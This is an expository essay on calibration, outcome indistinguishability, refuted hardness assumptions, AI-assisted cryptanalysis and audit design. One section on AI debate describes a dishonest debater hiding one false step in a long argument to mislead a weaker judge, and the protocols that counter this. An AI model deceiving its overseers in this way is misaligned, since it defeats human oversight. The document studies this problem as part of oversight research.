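A patient with a prediction of 1/2 may find this unsatisfying, because the limits are the observers' and do not affect what happens to her. Her file may lack the relevant facts, or it may contain them in a form that no feasible computation can use. Dwork and colleagues give the example of DNA, which identifies nearly everyone uniquely but does not determine whether a person will repay a loan. If facts are missing, someone can add new measurements to the files, let the tests use them, and keep correcting the predictor. Whenever an addition gives the tests a noticeable new advantage, the corrections bring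 the predictor closer to p* on average, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If the facts are there but no feasible computation can use them, more data about the patient will not help her.

### What an individual probability could mean

Her objection assumes that she has a true probability of survival. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) examined what such a probability could be and found every account unsatisfactory.

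The usual way to estimate the risk that Sam will die within a year is to find people like him and count the deaths among them. But people of Sam's age who smoke may have a different death rate from those who also share his diet and exercise habits. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his chance of failing from his failure rate in other subjects or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are reasonable, and they usually differ. Using everything known about a person to define the group does not solve the problem, because the group eventually shrinks to that person alone.

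Dawid then considers whether group frequencies can determine individual probabilities. Suppose a forecaster uses a certain body of information to assign a probability to each event in a long sequence. The average forecast must match the frequency of the event in every subset that the same information picks out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement on an infinite sequence, their forecasts must converge. Group frequencies therefore almost determine individual probabilities. However, one can change the forecasts for any finite number of individuals without violating the requirement, so it does not determine any particular individual's risk. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that meet the requirement whatever the data turn out to be.

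These probabilities also depend on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows past temperatures and wind speeds will give different forecasts from one who knows only when it rained. On days when the less informed forecaster gives 40%, the better informed forecaster's predictions vary but average 40%. A forecast of 40% can therefore be right for someone with limited information even if the weather is deterministic. OI makes probabilities depend on computing power as well, since its tests must be feasible to run.

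Dawid applies this view to Cain, a prisoner seeking parole. Dawid would assess the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Others could check Dawid's forecasts for many prisoners against what happened, but not how close his figure for Cain was to an objective risk, because Dawid thinks no such risk exists. Cain therefore cannot complain that the figure differs from his true probability, but he can complain that the assessor ignored a relevant fact. Dawid suggests that a statute could fix which characteristics assessors use, which would make their forecasts less specific but easier to validate, and that prisoners could appeal if something important was left out. The patient can still object in this narrower way. Passing the tests justifies a prediction only relative to the information and tests chosen, and someone has to justify that choice to her.

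### Calibration without knowledge

Passing may also fail to show that a forecaster knows anything. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rains. If the forecaster's method is deterministic, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that the calibration error is then always at least 50%.

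Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can be almost perfectly calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days without knowing anything about the weather. This holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses each day's weather, as long as the adversary can't see that day's random choice first.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature:

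1. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. The forecaster's loss is the squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days.
2. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over many days, the frequencies come close to the forecasts, and the expected loss is at most about 1/k.
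3. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who commits first to a randomised strategy can guarantee as good a result as one who moves second. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps the expected loss to about 1/k whatever Nature does.

For k = 20, the argument requires many more than k³ = 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

More demanding calibration tests have the same weakness. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every subsequence of days that a computer program could select based on past weather. Foster and Vohra stress that, at some distant date, the forecasts will match the past but need not be useful for predicting the future.

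Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, is a better test of expertise than the calibration score. It equals the calibration score plus a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. If wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% has a calibration score of 0 but a refinement score of 0.25, while a forecaster who sees the pattern scores 0 on both. The Brier score is useful for comparing forecasters, but a score of 0.25 on its own proves little, because nobody could do better if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses.

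Poor calibration is still informative. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time.

### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, say that a good test of forecasters should be complete, so that a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution passes with high probability, and sound, so that an uninformed forecaster rarely passes. Sandroni proved in 2003 that a test cannot have both properties if it gives a result after a fixed number of days and has to work for every possible Nature. If a forecaster who knows the true distribution passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that distribution is, then an uninformed forecaster can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence, which makes the test manipulable.

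The proof uses the same kind of game. If Nature announced a lottery over several distributions, that lottery would itself be a distribution, and the forecaster could pass by forecasting from it because the test is complete. The minimax theorem then gives a randomised strategy that works without the announcement. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret does not help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests, and a lottery over complete tests is also complete.

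There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. Some tests examine the whole forecasting method, including what it would have predicted after weather that never occurred, and may take unlimited time to finish. Others rule out some distributions in advance, so they no longer work for every Nature. A third kind compares forecasters. In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival makes a given forecast, and proved that an uninformed forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass comparative tests.

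Dwork and colleagues explain why Sandroni's theorem does not apply directly to distinguishers. Sandroni's forecaster only has to pass a test at least as often as the Nature that passes it least often. A predictor that satisfies OI has to make a distinguisher output 1 as often as the actual Nature does, no more and no less. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often when two groups have similar outcomes. If the real outcomes differ greatly between the groups, a predictor that treats the groups alike will make the distinguisher output 1 too often, so it will not satisfy OI.

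### Limits on the forecaster's computation

Sandroni's forecaster may need enormous computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) asked what happens if that power is limited.

They first showed that no forecasting method can be sure of passing every complete test that is somewhat more complex than itself. For a deterministic method, the tester runs the method and picks weather for each day that the method gave a probability of at most 1/2. After 20 days, the method's probability for the whole sequence is at most one in a million. The test fails a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below ε. Someone who knows the true distribution therefore fails with probability less than ε, because they fail only when a sequence with a true probability below ε occurs. But the method fails whenever the sequence occurs.

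Their second test is fast, but a forecaster who doesn't know the true distribution can pass it only if they can factor large numbers. The test reads the wet and dry days as a binary number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and they gave it a probability below ε after seeing the number. Again, a forecaster who knows the true distribution fails with probability less than ε.

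An uninformed forecaster must be able to pass on any sequence, so it must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then draw random lists of factors from the forecasts and check each list by multiplying it out. For ε = 0.01, this would find the correct factors after about 100 tries on average. So if no efficient algorithm can factor large numbers, no efficient uninformed forecaster can pass. Nature's task is easier because it can choose the primes first and multiply them. Fortnow and Vohra also built a fast test that an uninformed forecaster can pass only by solving every problem in the polynomial-memory class PSPACE.

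Passing a fast test can therefore be evidence of knowledge if the forecaster is known to have limited computing power. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a forecaster that passes a simple test is vastly more complicated than the test.

### Defensive forecasting

Many useful tests are much easier to pass than the factoring test. In 2005, Vovk and co-authors developed defensive forecasting, which treats the tests as bets against the forecasts and chooses each forecast so that those bets make no profit, whatever happens next.

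Suppose there are N tests, and test i gives weight wᵢ(x, p) to the error y − p, where x is the information available that day. The weights vary continuously with the forecast p, and their squares add up to at most 1. The forecaster keeps a running total Mᵢ of each test's weighted errors and considers

S(p) = M₁w₁(x, p) + … + M_N w_N(x, p)

The forecaster announces a p for which S(p) = 0. If S is positive for every p, the forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative for every p, 0. In each case S(p)(y − p) is at most 0 whether or not it rains. The sum of the squared totals changes each day by

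2S(p)(y − p) + (w₁² + … + w_N²)(y − p)² ≤ 1

After T days this sum is at most T, so no total exceeds √T in size and no test's average error exceeds 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 days. The method needs no randomness and works even if the adversary sees the forecast first. The earlier proof that deterministic forecasters fail does not apply, because it relies on a test that treats forecasts just below and just above 50% differently, and continuous weights rule out such a test.

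*Defensive Generation* extends this approach to outcomes with many categories or many dimensions and to infinite classes of tests. Its average error over T rounds also shrinks as 1/√T, and its computing time per round grows only logarithmically with T. One example is a daily joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check the average rainfall in each state and how rainfall varies together in pairs of states, such as whether storms that hit Massachusetts also tend to hit Rhode Island.

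Each day's forecast in this example allows only 51 patterns of rainfall across the country. A test that compared the actual rainfall with those patterns would probably reject the forecast on the first day. The tests in the class cannot make this comparison because they use only averages and products of pairs. The paper does not guarantee that the forecasts are close to a true distribution, and it does not assume that one exists.

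### What carries over to a fixed population

The results of Foster and Vohra, Sandroni, and Fortnow and Vohra, along with defensive forecasting, concern forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast. A predictor trained once and then tested on new cases cannot correct itself this way. Suppose the outcome occurs in either 10% or 90% of a population, and a predictor must be chosen without data. Its average prediction will be off by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two cases. Even if the predictor is chosen at random, it will be that far off at least half the time in one of the two cases.

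Sandroni's proof fails here because a lottery between the two populations is not a single population with independent outcomes. A sequential forecaster would be able to identify the population after a few dozen outcomes, but a fixed predictor has to make all its predictions before the first outcome.

Passing on fresh cases from a fixed population therefore shows that the predictor contains some information about that population. The population average is enough for calibration alone, but multicalibration requires information about each group. The sequential results do apply to systems that update after every outcome, such as a hospital model retrained daily. A long record of good calibration may then come more from the feedback than from anything the model has learned about disease. Fortnow and Vohra's idea has a fixed-population counterpart in the clique-counting result of Dwork and colleagues,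 where passing fast tests with queries requires the predictor to solve a hard problem.

### When two passing predictors disagree

Suppose a population has four equally sized groups, defined by age and blood pressure. One hospital predicts a disease from age alone, and another predicts it from blood pressure alone.

| Group | True rate | Prediction from age | Prediction from blood pressure | Both after reconciliation |
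|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high pressure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Old, low pressure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Young, high pressure | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Young, low pressure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, but one hospital puts an old patient with low blood pressure at a risk of 0.6 and the other at 0.2, so the patient might receive treatment at only one of them. Multicalibration rules out some predictors but still leaves more than one, because for any test class that is feasible to check on limited data, predictors that differ in this way can pass every test.

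Roth and colleagues reply that a large disagreement is evidence against at least one of the predictors. Suppose two predictors differ by more than ε on a fraction α of the population. Split these people by which predictor gives the higher prediction. One of the two sets contains at least α/2 of the population, and the predictors' averages over that set differ by more than ε. At least one of those averages must therefore differ from the actual average outcome in the set by ε/2 or more. That predictor fails the test "x is in this set and the outcome is 1." The original class may not include this test, because deciding who belongs to the set requires running both predictors.

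The Reconcile algorithm finds the set and predictor with the largest error, weighted by the size of the set. It shifts that predictor's values on the set so that their average matches the average outcome, and repeats until the two predictors differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of the population. As in the audit-and-update method, each correction lowers the corrected predictor's squared error, here by at least αε²/16 after rounding. If both predictors start with a squared error of at most 0.25 and α = ε = 0.1, Reconcile makes at most 8,000 corrections.

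In the example, four corrections make the predictors agree about everyone by moving both to 0.4 for the two groups on which they disagreed. Both are now more accurate, but they are still wrong by 0.2 about the other two groups. Roth and colleagues emphasise that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. The corrections also make the predictors miscalibrated, since the disease now occurs in 80% of those with prediction 0.6. A new calibration test would reveal the remaining errors here, so it makes sense to audit again after reconciling.

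### What reconciliation needs and what disagreement remains

Both parties have to agree on the data, or at least on how to collect them, and the algorithm needs data that neither party used for training. It needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) records, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 100,000 for α = ε = 0.1. For comparison, estimating a single rate to within 0.1 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population takes on the order of 1,000 records. The number of records the algorithm needs does not depend on how complicated the predictors are or how much information is recorded about each person.

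The parties must also accept predictors outside the families they started with. Researchers have often found equally accurate models that disagree about many individuals, a problem known as predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues explain that the problem persists because developers usually choose from a restricted family, such as decision trees of limited depth, and a reconciled model may fall outside that family.

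After reconciliation, the predictors may still differ slightly about everyone and greatly about a few people. Even a small difference can change a decision that depends on a threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and co-authors that makes the predictors agree on the best action for each individual as well as on the probabilities.

The remaining large differences may also be concentrated in one small group. Roth and colleagues show that the average predictions for a group that makes up a fraction μ of the population can differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α = ε = 0.01, the average predictions for a group that makes up 2% of the population could still differ by as much as 0.51.

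Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They cannot say what his true probability is, but they can guarantee that few people are in his position. Because such cases are rare, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. The guarantee assumes that the data represent the population. If the sample contains too few people like Kasey, they may make up much more than 1% of the population.

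They also propose "contestable" models, which come with a fixed set of data for settling challenges. Anyone can challenge a model by naming a group for which they think its predictions are wrong. If the group and its average error are both large enough, the model has to change. The number of challenges that one data set can support grows exponentially with its size, because only successful challenges change the model and each change lowers the model's squared error. Kasey cannot use this procedure for himself alone, because a group of one is too small. He would have to find many other people whom the model gets wrong in the same way.

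## What happens when the bound on the adversary no longer holds?

Many of the guarantees described so far hold only against tests with limited computing power. A stronger computer can break such a guarantee, and so can a faster algorithm, which lets the same computer run a test that used to take too long.

The change can be abrupt. If a pseudorandom function determines the outcomes, as in an earlier example, a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone passes every efficient test until someone can compute the function. It then fails badly, even though neither the predictor nor the population has changed.

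If an auditor runs a thousand tests on good data and finds no advantage, no later discovery can change the results of those tests. Claims that nobody could run a better test are less secure because they rest on hardness assumptions. In 2026, AI systems refuted or weakened several of these assumptions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

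OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier with no human input. The proof checker Lean confirmed both results. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to 0, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0.

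The fraction falls extremely slowly as n grows. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would be 1 at n = 65,536, so the algorithm would do no better than trying every combination. At a million variables, the exponent would be about 3% smaller than n. It would reach half of n only at n = 2²⁵⁶, which is more variables than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore has no practical use, but it takes away an assumption that many theorems rely on.

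It also counts the solutions, which refutes the counting version of the hypothesis (#ETH), under which counting solutions takes exponential time even if finding one does not.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. The hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^c) steps on formulas of length L for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, but it allows savings as small as the new algorithm's. Many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

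### What the refutation does to the case for query access

Dwork and colleagues' theorem about auditors with queries assumes that counting k-cliques in a network of n points takes at least about n^(αk) steps for some constant α > 0. ETH and #ETH were the main reasons to believe this.

The reduction from 3-SAT to k-clique first turns 3-SAT into the problem of colouring the N points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, with N roughly proportional to the number of variables. It then splits the points into k equal blocks and builds a new network with one point for every valid colouring of a single block. Two points in the new network are connected if their colourings cover different blocks and don't give connected points the same colour. A k-clique in the new network then contains one colouring for each block, and together these colour the whole original network.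 With N = 100 and k = 10, each block has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings, so the new network has at most about 590,000 points.

In general, each block has at most 3^(N/k) colourings. An algorithm that found k-cliques in n^(αk) steps would therefore solve the colouring problem in about 3^(αN) steps. If α could be made arbitrarily small by increasing k, ETH would be false. The same argument connects counting cliques with #ETH, because each valid colouring corresponds to exactly one k-clique.

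Both hypotheses are now false, so a very fast clique algorithm would no longer contradict them. But the refutation doesn't provide one, because the construction turns colouring problems into clique problems, and a fast clique algorithm would need a conversion in the other direction. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that the direct ways of writing a related clique problem as a satisfiability problem use too many variables, or conditions that are too long, for the new algorithms to give a comparable speedup.

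That related problem has k² points arranged in k rows, and the goal is to find a clique with one point from each row. There are kᵏ ways to choose the points. The Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out an algorithm that takes about 2ᵏ steps, which for k = 100 is about 10³⁰ instead of 10²⁰⁰. Szeider has therefore proposed a separate k × k Clique Hypothesis, which states that the exponent in the running time must grow as fast as k log k. If it is true, finding k-cliques again takes time with an exponent proportional to k, and counting them is at least as hard.

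This is weaker support than ETH gave, because the new hypothesis covers only deterministic algorithms and Dwork and colleagues also need a bound for randomised ones. It also assumes directly that a clique problem is hard, whereas under ETH that hardness followed from the hardness of a problem that researchers had attacked for decades. Dwork and colleagues had also cited a conjecture about the k-SUM problem, but *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists its best-known case, 3SUM, among the hypotheses refuted in 2026. A proof without assumptions seems far off. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026), nobody has proved even that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with its input.

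The assumption about counting cliques has thus lost its main support, but nobody has refuted it. Faster algorithms can still weaken the theorem by lowering α. In the earlier example, with k = 20 and networks of 1,000 points, the tests took about 10⁹ steps, while a predictor that passed them needed about 10³⁰ steps for α = 1/2. It would need only about 10¹⁵ for α = 1/4, and no more than the tests for α = 0.15. A larger k would restore the gap but shrink the theorem's tolerance, which is 1/(100k).

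The refutation doesn't affect the version of the theorem that assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial time, and Fortnow points out that it doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds too many variables. Cen and Alur's practical argument for query access is also unaffected, because it doesn't rely on complexity theory.

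### Weakened assumptions and broken schemes

Ciphers in daily use also depend on hardness assumptions. A security proof turns an attack on a scheme into an algorithm for a hard problem, but not the reverse, so an algorithm that outperforms known ones only on enormous inputs may leave every real key safe. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also distinguishes weakening a hardness assumption from breaking a standard.

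HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, failed at specific key sizes after surviving two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry of this lattice that nobody had exploited and used it to speed up the search for the key.

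The attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) notes that HAWK-256 was only a practice target and that the versions proposed for use were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Those remain impractical to attack because the running time is still exponential. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its claimed strength, which would remove much of its appeal. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that its designers withdrew it. No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack does not apply to other lattice schemes.

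Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 concern a more widely used assumption, learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about it modulo some number q, each with a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. The assumption is that with them, no efficient algorithm can find it, or equivalently, that no efficient test can tell these equations from ones with completely random right-hand sides.

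Plain LWE needs large keys. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE make them smaller by deriving many equations from one short list of numbers, which gives the lattice extra algebraic structure. The US standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA) use Module-LWE. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that most web browsers already support ML-KEM.

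*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assesses Anthropic's papers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed, the algorithm takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on plain LWE and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG regards this, together with other results in the papers, as evidence in favour of schemes that use unstructured lattices.

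The formula is little help in judging how hard real keys are to break. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. If every hidden constant were 1, n^(log n) would be only 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256, but CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks need much less computation, though still far too much to be practical. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, build on the refutation of ETH, and are only slightly faster than exponential.

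On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how close the findings come to a working attack. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

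### Does surviving attack count as evidence?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such discoveries strengthen the field. Goldwasser thinks confidence in a system should come from how well it withstands scrutiny and adapts to discoveries, not from the absence of attacks. She wants designers to choose key sizes that allow for AI's progress in codebreaking. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

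HAWK fits her account, because the attack came before anyone relied on the scheme. It also shows that two years of survival may be weak evidence of security if the attackers lacked the right tools, since survival counts only in proportion to the effort and skill behind the attacks.

It is hard to tell from a negative result how much effort went into the search. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on a shortened version of the cipher AES, it reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it to look for new ideas, and it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. During the work on HAWK, one AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. A report of a failed search therefore needs to describe how hard the searchers tried.

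### What audits could borrow

CIRG asks AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems they attacked, what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort went into each. Auditors of predictors could report their searches in the same way. "We found no test with an advantage above 0.02" is more informative when the auditors also list the learning algorithms, the number of records and the hours of computing. Readers can then see that the result is out of date once a similar search becomes a thousand times cheaper.

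Cryptographers also leave a margin between the best known attack and the strength of the key. Widening this margin is easy because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of an exhaustive search. It is harder for predictors, because with the audit-and-update method, a predictor may have to be ten times as large to pass tests ten times as large. Dwork and Tankala's supersimulators can pass much larger tests, but the known bounds on their size are impractically large.

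A safety margin in data is much easier to provide than one in computation. The number of records needed to estimate the results of N tests to within ε grows as log N/ε², so going from a million tests to a trillion only doubles the records, although running the tests takes a million times as long. For all tests that a 1,000-bit program can describe, and ε = 0.05, this formula gives about 280,000 records, up to a constant factor. Nobody could run all those tests today, but an auditor who keeps enough records, and does not let the developer train on them, can run new tests from this class as they become feasible.

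Predictors are harder to open to public attack because testing them can require private data, such as medical and financial records. An auditor could keep the records and run tests that outsiders submit. This would be similar to the proposed contestable models, where people can challenge a prediction by naming a group.

Planned replacement carries over more directly. CIRG recommends systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly, and hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) also argues for variety, including hash-based schemes, which his own company uses. A good hybrid cipher stays secure as long as one of its parts does. Two predictors offer less protection because both may make the same error, but large disagreements between them show where one is wrong. A hospital could keep a simpler model ready in case the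 main one fails a new test.

### Letting the stronger party do the work

All these remedies require the auditor to estimate what an adversary can compute. Interactive proofs avoid this for some problems. A powerful but untrusted prover does the hard computation, and a weaker verifier checks it, catching false claims with high probability.

For example, suppose an AI system claims that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. It can support the claim with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so none can be larger. The check works no matter how powerful or dishonest the system is. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to give proofs of this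 kind along with its answers.

Predictions about the world have no such equations, so the verifier needs data. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff gave the verifier some labelled examples of its own. The verifier talks to a prover who claims to have found a good rule from a known class. If the prover is honest, the verifier should end up with a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, should have little chance of getting the verifier to accept a much worse rule.

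They showed that checking can take much less data than learning. For one class with VC dimension d, the verifier needs on the order of √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the tolerance, while learning takes on the order of d. For d = 10,000, the verifier needs about 100 times fewer. This is possible because checking data against a distribution that someone has already written down takes fewer samples than learning the distribution.

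Another of their protocols covers rules that combine a few parities, on uniformly distributed inputs. The prover can ask for the label of any input, while the verifier sees only random examples, and such rules have long seemed hard to learn from random examples. The verifier can still use the prover's answers because it already knows some of the labels and the prover can't tell which.

Interaction doesn't always help much. The same paper describes a class for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning, and in 2023 Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d examples. The guarantee also covers only the rule's average error, which may be low even when errors in small groups are large. It requires the verifier's own examples to represent the population, in place of a bound on the adversary.

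### Debate between two strong systems

Some questions have no known proof that a weak verifier could check. In AI debate, two strong systems argue in front of a weaker judge, often a person. One breaks its argument into steps, the other picks a step to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to decide.

A dishonest debater can build an argument of 100 steps with one false step that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest debater might need far more computing power than its opponent to win.

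Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the second debater's task. A prover splits its claim into steps, and an estimator assigns each step a probability of being true. The debate continues on one step, where the prover must argue that the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the prover can't tell which step is false either, it can't exploit these estimates. If the estimates treat the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion.

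The estimates here serve as a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the distinguisher. They can be wrong as long as the prover cannot detect the errors. The honest side therefore needs computing power comparable to its opponent's, not enough to find every flaw. The guarantee still holds after an advance in algorithms that both sides have, but a method that only one side knows could break it.

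The protocol's guarantee also requires a true claim to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. Otherwise, an honest prover with a sound argument of 100 steps loses if the estimator can justify a probability of only 99% for each step. Many mathematical proofs are not stable, since a single false step invalidates them. The judge must also decide the final small questions correctly, and training must produce debaters that play well.

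Experiments with simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker model judges from 48% to 76%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without this difference in information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The obfuscated arguments problem concerns a difference in computing power, so success with hidden texts is only indirect evidence that debate can overcome it.

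## How would an audit of predictions be specified, and does it work on real data?

Suppose a health authority wants to audit a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It first has to decide which patients and outcomes count, which tests to run, and how much error to accept. It can then check whether any of the tests distinguishes the model's predictions from real outcomes. The table gives one possible specification, with illustrative figures.

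| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Predictor | One fixed version of the model, which the developer deposits before the audit |
| Population | All adults discharged from the region's hospitals in the following six months |
| Outcome | An unplanned return to any hospital in the region within 30 days, according to the regional register |
| Tests | "The patient is in group S, the prediction is in range R, and the patient returned", for 50 groups and 20 ranges, on a list fixed before anyone sees the outcomes |
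| Access | Recorded predictions, group memberships and outcomes (sample access) for patients the auditor picks at random |
| Tolerance | An advantage of at most 0.05 for every test |
| Confidence | At most a 5% chance that any of the 1,000 estimates is off by more than 0.02 |
| Result | Pass if every estimate is at most 0.03, fail if any is above 0.07, otherwise collect more records |
| Failure | Hospitals stop using the predictions for the affected group until a corrected model passes |

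The tests use ranges of predictions rather than exact values because auditors cannot reliably estimate the expected calibration error (ECE). A fixed list of tests avoids the computation needed to search a rich class, but a pass then covers only those tests.

The thresholds for passing and failing allow for error in the estimates. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the true advantage, an estimate of 0.03 or less means the true advantage is at most 0.05, and an estimate above 0.07 means it is more than 0.05.

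### How many records the audit needs

To estimate the advantage of a test, the auditor averages y − p(x) over all the records, counting 0 for patients outside the group or range. Each record contributes a number between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent numbers of this kind is off by more than t:

Pr[error > t] ≤ 2e^(−nt²/2)

With N tests, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most N times this bound. This step is called a union bound. Setting the result equal to 0.05 gives

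n = 2 · ln(2N/0.05) / t²

For 1,000 tests and an error of 0.02, n is about 53,000 records. The number grows slowly with more tests, reaching about 88,000 for a million. It grows much faster with precision, and halving the error to 0.01 for the original 1,000 tests raises it to about 212,000. The records also have to be independent, so a patient discharged five times should not count as five patients.

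Hoeffding's inequality gives 53,000 records because it covers the worst case. If about 10% of patients return and the predictions are reasonably good, y − p(x) is usually close to 0, and a normal approximation gives roughly 3,700 records.

### Small groups

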